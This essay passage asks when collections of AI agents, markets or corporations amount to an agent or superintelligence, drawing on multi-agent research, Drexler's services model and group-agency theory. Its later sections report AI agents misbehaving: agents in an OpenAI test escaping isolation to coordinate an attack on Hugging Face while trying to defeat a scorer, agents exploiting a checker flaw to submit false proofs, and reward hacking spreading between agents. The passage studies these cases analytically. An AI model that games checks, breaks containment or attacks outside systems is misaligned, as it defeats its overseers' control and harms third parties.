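The paper's most striking figures are that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. This measure is based on the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by only about 10 to 30%, and error amplification no longer significantly predicted success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

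These results are evidence against the idea that more agents are always better. They are weaker evidence about collective superintelligence, because the researchers divided a fixed budget among at most four agents, whereas a company trying to build a superintelligence would add both agents and computation. The company would also choose problems that no single agent can solve, where a group has the most room to help. The financial results suggest that a group can help a great deal with such problems if they can be split into parts.

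*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines larger teams of agents building software applications. Its title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book in which Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. As the team grew, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per agent fell to a minimum at around eight agents and then rose, while total use kept increasing.

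A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a job takes 64,000 tokens, the agents divide it equally, and each agent spends 1,000 tokens on messages with each colleague. One agent working alone uses 64,000 tokens. In a team of eight, each agent uses 8,000 tokens on the work and 7,000 on messages, for a total of 15,000. In a team of sixteen, each uses 4,000 on the work and 15,000 on messages, for a total of 19,000. A team of eight minimizes the tokens used per agent, but together the eight use 120,000, almost twice as many as one agent alone. A buyer therefore can't use this minimum to determine which team is cheapest or which builds the best software.

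Much larger groups can work well when a job can be divided. The dozens of copies of Claude that rewrote Bun could translate its files mostly separately, and they had a compiler and tests to catch their mistakes. PlanCraft tasks can't be divided this way.

### Copies, economies and societies

Genewein and colleagues consider four routes to ASI: larger scale, new kinds of algorithm, self-improvement, and coordination among many AGI systems. They describe two ways to organise a group of systems. In an agent economy, each agent responds to its own incentives, and prices or auctions determine who does what. In a centralised collective, many agents, perhaps all copies of one model, follow a common plan.

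Centralisation might suit AI systems better than it suits people. Suppose a company has 10,000 workers and each manager can supervise ten people. News from the workers passes through three layers of managers to reach the chief executive. If each layer passes on 80% of what matters, the chief executive hears about half. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AGI chief executive that could talk to every employee directly. Copies of one model might also agree on their goals, which employees often don't.

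Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage isn't automatic. Today's agents lose information when they pass messages, and a coordinator that receives 10,000 reports has to take them all in. An AGI chief executive would need to hold more conversations than a human one and have a much larger working memory. Genewein and colleagues expect both ways of organising to be useful, and think it is better to ask which will arise in which situation. They also warn that a persuasive or malicious agent could mislead a whole network.

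In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They point out that major transitions in life on Earth, from multicellular organisms to human culture, have been highly social, and they expect the next intelligence explosion to be social too.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) makes a similar case in more detail. It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, and the paper describes the accounting system as "functionally more intelligent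 than he was".

Evans and colleagues expect AI agents to extend this pattern by copying themselves. An agent with a hard problem could start several copies, give each a part of the problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could start its own group, which would disband once it had solved that part. They imagine billions of people working with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions.

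Developers now correct models mainly by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They would put as much effort into institutions as into the agents. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues would give AI agents similar roles and have some audit others, with people still taking part. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring system for discrimination.

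Their evidence about current models supports their conclusion less than it first appears to. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct each other. The researchers prompted and amplified these debates, and concluded that they account for the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewards only correct answers also makes the debates more common. This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning. But Kim and colleagues would count each of these models as a single agent, and if one model can hold the debate by itself, there is less need for a society of them.

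The historical argument has a similar weakness. Humans had to combine many minds because nobody could enlarge a brain or copy what it knew, but developers can train a larger model. Evans and colleagues go too far when they call the idea of a single vast mind "almost certainly wrong", since the past success of groups doesn't show that a larger individual would fail. Their claim that institutions will matter is better supported, because companies already run many agents at once and somebody has to decide what each may do.

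### Drexler's services

Drexler proposed a less dramatic way for limited systems to add up to superintelligence, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text. To translate superhumanly well, a service might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology. But each job ends once the text is translated, and if developers optimise the service for both quality and cost, they will remove any computation that doesn't improve the translation.

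Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities as people need them. A collection of services can have this ability without any one service being able to do everything. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new type of scan. One service clarifies what the hospital wants, and another suggests designs. Others build and test the software, monitor it in use and upgrade it when doctors report problems. The collection gains a new service without any part of it needing an ongoing goal related to scans or to its own growth.

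Drexler uses the same picture to explain how AI could speed up its own development. As AI advances, it will gradually automate human tasks, including the tasks that make up AI research. The improvement happens across a whole industry of tools and laboratories, rather than in a single agent that repeatedly rewrites itself, as in many older scenarios. The systems that do the research need not modify themselves. When Drexler wrote, researchers were already using programs to search for better neural network designs.

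He expected fundamental ideas to depend on people for some time. By Amdahl's law, if people had to supply a twentieth of the work and worked no faster than before, automating all the rest would speed up research at most 20-fold. That could still fit two decades of progress into a year, with no AI system in charge of the research.

CAIS can include agents as products. A customer might order one to manage a warehouse, and the development services would build it for that job. Drexler claimed that a general-purpose agent would offer nothing of substantial value that the services couldn't already provide. He also thought advanced services would probably come first, so people could use them to contain any dangerous agent that somebody built later. He didn't claim that the services themselves would be safe, since they could empower bad actors, help people build dangerous agents or make products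 more addictive.

### Would one agent do better?

Ngo doubts that narrow services can cover the hardest jobs. In his 2020 essays, he argues that nobody could train an AI system to be a chief executive through millions of attempts at running a company, because each attempt takes years. He expects the first system that does the job well to have learned general skills elsewhere and applied them to it. If he is right, the most valuable system would be a generalist, and splitting it into services might lose the understanding that connects one decision to the next.

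In a 2019 blog review of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander made an economic objection much like Gwern's and said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

Drexler answers that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that human oversight makes a service more valuable. This is convincing for slow decisions in which the owners will want a say, such as where to build a factory, but less so for defending a computer network, where an attack may be over before a person can review the options.

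Language models have since given both sides some support. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single type of general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This fits Ngo's expectation that broad skills would carry over to new jobs. Drexler accepted that language models had also significantly, though not decisively, weakened the original report's argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that people seemed likely to build them.

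He still thought the broad picture was right. A general model can fill a narrow role once a developer has adapted it with instructions or further training, and it can acquire its knowledge without acting in the world. He now favoured what he called open agencies, in which some models propose plans, others look for flaws in them, and people choose. The models can differ in training and need not remember earlier rounds, which would make it harder for them to collude. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such an arrangement would perform somewhat worse on tasks where every step depends on the last. Companies might well accept that loss for a decision about a factory but not for routine programming.

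Another objection, in line with Ngo's view of collectives, is that the connected services may together amount to an agent. Drexler replies that even if every service is a rational agent with its own utility function, the system they form need not maximise any utility function, especially if the services compete. This shows that a collection of services can avoid being an agent, but not that a given collection will, and Drexler calls for further study of how to avoid agent-like behaviour.

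As long as doctors approve each upgrade to the hospital's software, they decide what it is for and whether a change has helped. But suppose the hospital asks for fewer missed tumours and lets the monitoring service send its findings straight to the services that design, build and install the next version. The connected services then keep changing the software until the number of missed tumours falls, much as the drug laboratory's loop kept proposing molecules until one passed. Each service still does the same bounded task as before.

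## When does a collection of systems become an agent?

A collection of systems becomes an agent when it has a way to settle what it believes and wants as a whole, and acts on the result. Exchanging messages isn't enough, and neither is having the same aim. By this standard, the hospital's connected services are probably an agent, since their record of missed tumours works as a shared belief and reducing the number missed works as a shared goal.

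### Beliefs, goals and the means to act

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known theory of group agency. In List's version, as Fourie summarises it, an agent has states that represent how things are and others that represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on its surroundings based on both. A drug research group could meet these conditions. Its database of test results represents the molecules, its agreed target sets its goal, and its chemists and robots do the work.

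The definition does not require a brain. In a 2021 paper, List extended the theory to AI and argued that agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". A group agent made of AI systems would be a social agent with electronic members.

List means this literally. He argues that social scientists describe firms, courts and states as pursuing goals, and couldn't otherwise make sense of what they do. This argument is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it means we have to check separately whether each group is an agent. Everyone in a bus queue wants a bus, but describing the queue as an agent doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from the people in it.

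### Three votes that don't add up

A group can hold beliefs that most of its members reject. Suppose a committee of three has to judge whether a molecule blocks an enzyme and whether it is safe. The committee will start a trial only if it finds both to be true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
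| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but by majority vote the committee accepts that the molecule blocks the enzyme, accepts that it is safe, and denies that both are true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that it isn't limited to majority voting. If a group treats its members equally and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition, some combination of individually consistent votes will leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete views.

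The committee could vote only on P and Q and deduce from the results whether both are true. It would then start the trial, although two of its three members think the molecule fails on P or Q. Or it could vote only on whether both are true and cancel the trial, but to stay consistent it would then have to reject P or Q, even though a majority accepts each. If it accepted P in January and Q in February, it might contradict itself by voting in March on whether both are true without regard to the earlier votes.

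This independence is modest, because anyone who knew all the votes and the committee's rule could work out the group's position. The dilemma shows how a group can have beliefs of its own, but an agent also needs goals, and a spreadsheet could apply the same rule without having any.

Goals raise a similar problem. Suppose the first member ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is the same cycle that cost the agent in the money pump $3. None of the three would accept all of those swaps alone, but the group will if it votes on each swap separately. To pursue a goal steadily, the group needs a way to carry decisions over from one vote to the next, such as a plan or a rule against buying back what it has given up.

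### Do groups act, or only their members?

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objects that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. In Fourie's summary, he accepts that the corporation also shapes its members' intentions, but he thinks a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, while people have them literally because they have conscious minds. Another critic, Lewis, argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act and are responsible for their actions, so talk of collective agency is at most shorthand.

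Lewis was mainly concerned with blame. A group could be an agent in List's sense even if we held only individuals responsible. Velasquez's point about consciousness would apply equally to a single AI system that wasn't conscious, so we can't use it to distinguish a group of such systems from its members.

His point about origins matters more in practice. Changing the committee's voting rule will decide whether the trial goes ahead, even if its members keep all their beliefs. So we can't always control a group by controlling what its members believe and want, as we should be able to if everything the group does starts with them.

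Michael Bratman's account of shared agency falls between one group mind and a crowd of individuals. He explains shared agency through individual plans that fit together. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs each intend to get it down by adjusting to the other, and we don't need a third mind to explain how they manage it. Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people can't be morally responsible, but a collective with a decision procedure can.

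### A guessing game for ten language models

List's conditions are hard to measure. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested the narrower question of whether a group of models behaves as an integrated whole or as a collection. In the main experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies couldn't communicate and weren't told the size of the group. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low.

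Copies that think alike do badly at this game. If the target is 64 and all ten name the same number, the total can be 60 or 70 but never 64. They would reach 64 if six said 6 and four said 7, but nobody assigns those roles.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things give together but none gives alone. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin by itself shows whether the two match. One of the study's scores is

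$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

V is the group's error in a round, and Xₖ is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. A positive score means that the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess provides on its own.

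Suppose there are two agents, and the error has two equally likely values and stays the same in the next round. If the agents guess independently and at random, and the error depends on whether their guesses match, the whole reveals 1 bit about the next error and each guess reveals nothing, so S is 1. If the agents always make the same guess and that guess determines the error, each guess reveals the full bit, so S is 1 − 2 = −1. Agreement between agents can therefore hide synergy, as Riedl recognises.

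Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first, a plain prompt, explained only the game. The second gave each copy a persona, including an occupation, a personality and values. The third used personas and also told each copy to think about what the other agents might do.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled evidence of synergy | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weaker on the score above |
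| Sets of three agents predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest groups | More groups | Most groups |

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection into a coordinated group, but the groups' overall success rates didn't differ significantly between prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information the agents had in common) predicted success on its own. Groups did better when they had both, which makes sense because they needed a common target and different contributions to it.

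*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* discusses Riedl's work as a way to check whether a team of models is really more than the sum of its parts. <br>

This 2026 paper describes the instruction to think about others as steering the groups from chaotic behaviour to stable behaviour.

The test is much less useful for diagnosing a single group. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the score above, no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Synergy also isn't evidence of a goal, since Riedl notes that it arises in very simple systems too. In this study the researcher supplied the goal, and copies that followed a single plan in lockstep could score below zero.

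### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

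Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method, and they were looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. They mostly hoped the attack would show them how the automatic scorer worked. They believed it would read the records of their work and reject a dishonest solution. Hundreds of agents were trying to defeat this check, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI didn't use one.

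Some of what the agents built looks like parts of a group agent. The shared messages kept information available after individual agents had stopped. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor that had the same task and more computing budget left. That successor became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

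The agents also developed rules about who could change shared files and when others could object. In one team, the agent responsible for a file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only one agent could write there. It announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody vetoed the plan. In another case, an agent asked to email a researcher for access to data but dropped the idea after a single veto. A veto rule can give a group a position that most members don't share, as the committee's voting rule can.

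The best evidence for a group goal is that some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. If each agent cared only about its own score, we would expect it to avoid such experiments. But several of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they may have had little to lose. An individual agent can also want to help its peers without the group having a goal.

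Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive: 97 were classified as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the collective. The researchers didn't check these classifications carefully, and they warn that their AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

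Not all the agents followed the rules, either. One allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Others ignored requests to wait or overwrote each other's work. Activity fell sharply when many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once on 12 July. That is weak evidence about how much the group depended on its leaders, because the attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer.

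This looks most like many agents with similar aims, some of which formed temporary teams. Bratman's idea of plans that fit together describes most of the cooperation. The teams with recognised owners and vetoes came closest to being group agents. Agents also imitated each other, since participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the active agents after one made a breakthrough. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that its task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it".

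### Cheats and protesters at a mathematics conference

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind set up a simulated conference where 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. The agents could send messages and read each other's successful proofs. All used Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, but each had a randomly chosen mathematical specialty, according to tbreak. The instructions forbade cheating. The researchers hadn't set out to study cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

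After the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one found a flaw in the automatic checker. Within 27 minutes, agents had produced false solutions to the other 34. Clark (2026) reports the researchers' breakdown in *Import AI 472*. Nine percent of the agents exploited the flaw readily, 5% hesitated and then joined in, 24% refused and protested, and 62% never noticed it. Some of the agents that changed their minds had seen false proofs pass and concluded that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Others had lost problems to agents that cheated with far less effort.

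The protesters complained to the organisers, posted public warnings and in one case went on strike. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was monitoring the complaints and the agents had no way to remove a false proof or penalise the agent that submitted it.

The conference accepted the false proofs, although the cheats would have lost by 24 to 14 if the agents that took a side had voted. As in the discursive dilemma, the collective result differed from what most of those with a view would have chosen. But a faulty program decided what counted as solved, and the agents had no procedure for overruling it, so the result wasn't a separate view held by the conference. The agents were individuals in conflict, and some of them copied others.

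### When copying looks like teamwork

Behaviour can spread through a group without the group having any plan. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code just to get past the test. In the early experiments, which all used one OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% broke it, and when they could see only honest work, 4% did.

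Shared instructions caused some of the cheating, even without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 given neither that sentence nor an example. If isolated copies behave the same way under the same instructions, we don't need a group agent to explain why they all do it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, which suggests that the network had not adopted cheating as a common strategy.

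A group agent would need some way to carry its aim forward. In another experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on their next problem if they stayed in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% compared with 32%), so the tendency stayed largely with the individual agent and its history.

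### Are a thousand copies one agent?

About 95% of the agents in the July incident were copies of one model, and so were all 100 at the conference. Copies have the same weights (the numbers set during training), so they tend to respond similarly to the same input, but they don't automatically have the same memory. If one copy learns that a bridge has closed, a copy on another machine may still plan a route across it. By List's conditions, a thousand copies working separately aren't a single agent, because they have no shared picture of the world to act on.

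At the conference, copies of the same model diverged so far that some cheated and others protested. In July, some agents were worried enough about impersonation to start signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted keys for checking the signatures. They were treating other copies of the same model as separate parties who might deceive them.

Copies can even have conflicting goals that we would describe in the same words. If each copy wants credit for solving a problem, and only the first to solve it gets credit, one copy's success is another's failure. This conflict doesn't arise if they all just want the problem solved, since it doesn't matter which of them solves it. Ngo's expectation that identical agents will largely share goals is therefore more likely to hold when the copies want the same outcome than when each wants something for itself.

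Copies may be able to coordinate without communicating, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. But this can fail when they need to make different choices. Suppose a thousand copies are deciding whether to use a server that will crash if they all connect. A copy that decides to wait has some reason to think the others will wait too, but then nobody uses the server. Similarly, ten copies that all name the same whole number can't reach a total of 64.

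Whether copies of a model form one agent depends more on how people connect them than on their weights. In the Bun rewrite, many copies of Claude worked from one plan and used the same tests to correct a shared set of files. The copies and the harness connecting them could together count as one agent. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have more trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

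Honeybee colonies are a useful comparison, since the bees are close relatives but not copies. When a swarm needs a new nest, scouts inspect sites and dance longer for better ones, and other scouts follow the dances. Most scouts inspect only one site, so the swarm chooses between sites that hardly any individual bee has compared. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, the whole swarm moves there, including the scouts that danced for other sites. The agents in July were far more intelligent than bees, but they had no procedure that committed all of them to a decision.

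Even if copies are separate agents, a flaw in one may appear in all of them. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misaligned behaviour could arise in many instances at once, and that a group of individually safe agents is often unsafe. Vaid recommends testing models while they can see other agents' graded work. The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Testing only single copies of the OpenAI model in the early experiments would have shown a cheating rate of 7% and missed the 94% rate.

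## Do comparisons with markets and networks confuse computation with agency?

Some of these comparisons confuse computation with agency, but most of the well-known ones do not. A market can solve problems that none of its participants could solve, but this is not evidence either way about whether the market has goals. A firm does have goals, but these come from how its members reach decisions, and it would still have them if it computed far less.

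### What a price works out

The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 article on the use of knowledge in society is the classic account of how an economy can use facts scattered among millions of people, most of whom will never meet. In his example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people use less of it, without needing to know which mine closed or even that one did.

Suppose four workshops each want one tonne of tin a month. The most they would pay is $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000, depending on how easily each could switch to another metal. With three tonnes for sale, the price settles between $10,000 and $20,000, and the last workshop goes without. If a mine closes and only two tonnes remain, the price rises above $20,000, and the workshop that would pay no more than that switches to aluminium. The market has then solved

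$$\max_{x} \sum_{i} v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i} x_i \leq S$$

Here v is the most workshop i would pay for a tonne, x is 1 if it gets one and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the number of tonnes for sale. With two tonnes, the best possible total is $70,000. A planner would need all four values to find this allocation, but each workshop knew only its own value and the price. In a real economy with millions of goods, a planner would have little hope of collecting the values.

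The result depends on competition and on the trades not harming anyone outside the market. Nobody chose the problem that the market solves. Because v measures what a workshop can pay, a poor maker of hospital equipment may lose its tin to a rich maker of garden ornaments.

*A market is a neural network* extends the comparison to modern AI. Each firm takes inputs from other firms and passes on its outputs, rather like an artificial neuron, and firms learn from consumers' payments what to make more of. But developers train a neural network to reduce a single measure of error they have chosen, while each firm in a market tries to increase its own profit, often at another firm's expense.

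### Slow AI and ancient superintelligence

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks it is a mistake to compare AI only with an individual human mind. His *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) groups the three systems together because each reduces the world to a narrow kind of input and then looks for patterns. A computer takes bits, a market takes prices, and a tax office takes the entries on a form. The systems differ mainly in how they get information. Markets offer people something for it, bureaucracies demand it, and machines scavenge it.

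Danzig therefore suggests treating a machine that keeps changing more like a junior official, whom managers put on probation, supervise, audit and perhaps promote. By contrast, engineers usually test a machine before release and then trust it.

DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems because they process information and coordinate millions of people. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross helped popularise a similar idea in a 2017 talk, describing corporations as old, slow AIs. He compared making a profit to breathing, since a company may exist to build rockets but has to make money to keep building them.

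The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen is one of the main theorists of the "global brain", the idea that computer networks tie people and machines into a single system for processing information, with web pages as neurons and hyperlinks as synapses. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms that would let the web learn, for instance by strengthening the links that readers often follow. Heylighen sees the global brain as an emerging system whose parts work together in a goal-directed way, which is a much stronger claim than Hayek made about prices.

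Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk in which Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. One of his examples was Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing. Managers can't teach every worker everything about building a car, so they choose the most useful facts about the wider process, which workers can use to improve their own step.

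RAND, an American research institute, claimed in a 2026 essay that "a distributed superintelligence is already here". It argued that millions of models and agents, as they spread and coordinate, can together do things that no single model can.

### From solving problems to having aims

The comparisons become an argument about agency when somebody adds two more premises:

1. A market solves problems that no individual can solve.
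2. Anything that solves problems that no individual can solve is superintelligent.
3. A superintelligence has aims of its own.
4. So a market has aims of its own.

The argument works only if "superintelligent" has one meaning throughout. There are three obvious candidates.

| Meaning of "superintelligent" | Is everything that solves problems beyond any individual superintelligent? | Must a superintelligence have aims? |
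|---|---|---|
| Better than any individual at some task | Yes | No, since a calculator has none |
| Far better than humans in nearly all domains | No | Nobody has shown this |
| A highly capable mind with aims of its own | No | Yes, by definition |

No single meaning makes both premises true. The argument seems persuasive only to someone who starts with the weakest meaning and then switches to the strongest.

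The weakest meaning of "superintelligence" applies to almost everything. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's remark that bats beat us at interpreting sonar and calculators beat us at arithmetic. RAND's test is also too broad, because a toolbox can do things that no single tool can. RAND may well be right that governments should pay more attention to the models and agents already in wide use, but that advice doesn't depend on calling them a superintelligence.

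The middle meaning is Bostrom's own. Existing institutions don't meet it, which is why AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* counts a corporation as superintelligent only in a limited sense. Genewein and colleagues set a still higher standard, which requires exceeding a large corporation, so a corporation could hardly meet it.

The strongest meaning of "superintelligence" comes partly from fiction. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces it to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 about AI that would become superintelligent and have its own interests and goals. People with this picture in mind will naturally ask what a superintelligence wants, but that question has no answer for the tin market.

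### Who makes the mistake?

Hayek does not confuse computation with agency. In later work he explicitly denied that a market has a purpose. He used the word "catallaxy" for an order that arises when people with different ends trade with each other, and contrasted it with a household or a firm, whose members work towards shared ends.

Danzig doesn't confuse computation with agency either. He calls markets intelligent, but quotes the political scientist Charles Lindblom's description of them as "mindless and purposeless". His account is weaker where he treats opacity as a mark of intelligence because people tend to dismiss a system they fully understand as "just computation". That may accurately describe how people talk, but as a definition it would mean that a chess program becomes less intelligent whenever somebody works out how it chose a move.

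Weyl comes closer to attributing agency. He thinks a technological system's intelligence lies less in its success at human-like tasks than in its ability to monitor its own functioning and respond by an internal logic. He compares superintelligence with James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, in which life and its surroundings regulate themselves as one system. If intelligence means self-regulation, a superintelligence will at least resemble an agent, but Weyl would have to show separately that each of his examples regulates itself. Among religions, the Catholic Church has procedures for settling its doctrine and changing its rules, while Hinduism has no equivalent.

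Writers who say that corporations have goals rarely infer this from the corporations' computing power. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* points out that corporations act to fulfil their missions, which a board can write down. *The UFAI among us*, whose title refers to "unfriendly" AI, argues that an AI built out of people could develop goals that differ from theirs, and that most of us already belong to one. It attributes such goals to corporations even though it considers them poor AI designs, because they pass information down a hierarchy much better than they pass it up.

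*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* is more open to the charge of confusing computation with agency. It argues that organisations are intelligent partly because they can be modelled as having preferences, as economists often do. But Shah's twitching robot can be modelled that way too, so the model is evidence of a goal only if it helps us predict what the organisation will do next.

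Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the comparison in reverse. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* argues that large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and print, and that we shouldn't view them primarily as intelligent agents. A price summarises who wants what, losing most of the detail but keeping enough to be useful. A language model summarises what people have written in the same way. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers.

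That is a good description of where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show that the model lacks goals. Lawyers also get most of their knowledge from what other people have written, and they are agents. Similarly, a market's cleverness doesn't show that the market has goals.

A better argument from Farrell and colleagues is that humans and other animals perceive a changing world, revise their models of it and design new goals, while large models simply sample and generate text. This is a claim about how the systems work, so evidence can count against it, and much has since emerged that does. The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun ran code, read the errors and tried again, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face set themselves aims nobody had given them. Farrell and colleagues did allow that future systems might be more like agents. James Evans, one of the four authors, later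 co-wrote the 2026 paper that predicts trillions of AI agents.

### Would a company beat a good Go player?

Yudkowsky's side of the debate argues that the comparison overrates companies. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he helped to found, goes through the abilities people expect of a machine superintelligence and concludes that corporations lack most of them.

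As with teams of AI agents, size helps most when the members can divide the work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion.

Adding people helps little with such a task, as a rough calculation shows. If skill at Go follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Hiring a hundred times as many players improves the best one by only one standard deviation or so. AlphaGo surpassed the best human player, which no amount of hiring would have achieved.

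Voting doesn't help much either. Arbital cites the game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a crowd of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee. Companies are also limited because they consist of people. A company can't think faster than its members, because adding people doesn't speed up a chain of thought, and it can't redesign their brains. Managers may not even want to know what their staff think. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass managers.

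A company's members also have their own interests. A chief executive could help the company by having a rival murdered, but the shareholders would get most of the benefit and the executive would go to prison. Arbital concludes that no corporation pursues its interests as single-mindedly as Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maker, and that even tobacco companies employ people who would object to being turned into paperclips.

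This criticism is convincing about capability, and it makes it hard to argue that living with corporations shows AI can't be very dangerous. But it does not show that corporations lack agency. Arbital accepts that they can plan, understand their situation and deceive people, since their members can do these things. A corporation may therefore be an agent without being much of a superintelligence. A market solves enormous problems without any plan, so it is closer to being a superintelligence without being an agent.

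Most of the limits might also disappear if the members weren't human. A company staffed by copies of an AI model could speed up its employees by buying faster chips, copy its best strategist a thousand times, and retrain the whole workforce at once. Fear of prison wouldn't restrain its executives. The attack on Hugging Face shows that copies don't automatically cooperate, so such a company would still need ways to settle disagreements. But today's companies are a poor guide to how capable it could become.

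### Is it "only computation"?

Other critics object to attributing wants or experiences to machines of any kind. The most direct is Lance Fortnow, who denies that computers want anything. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), he starts from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which only follows simple instructions. Very simple instructions can produce behaviour that nobody can predict. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no general method can tell from any program's code whether its output will have some interesting property. Fortnow argues that our failure to understand a program is not evidence that it has desires.

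He is right about that, and the same goes for markets. Nobody can reliably predict share prices, but that is little reason to think the stock market has hidden intentions.

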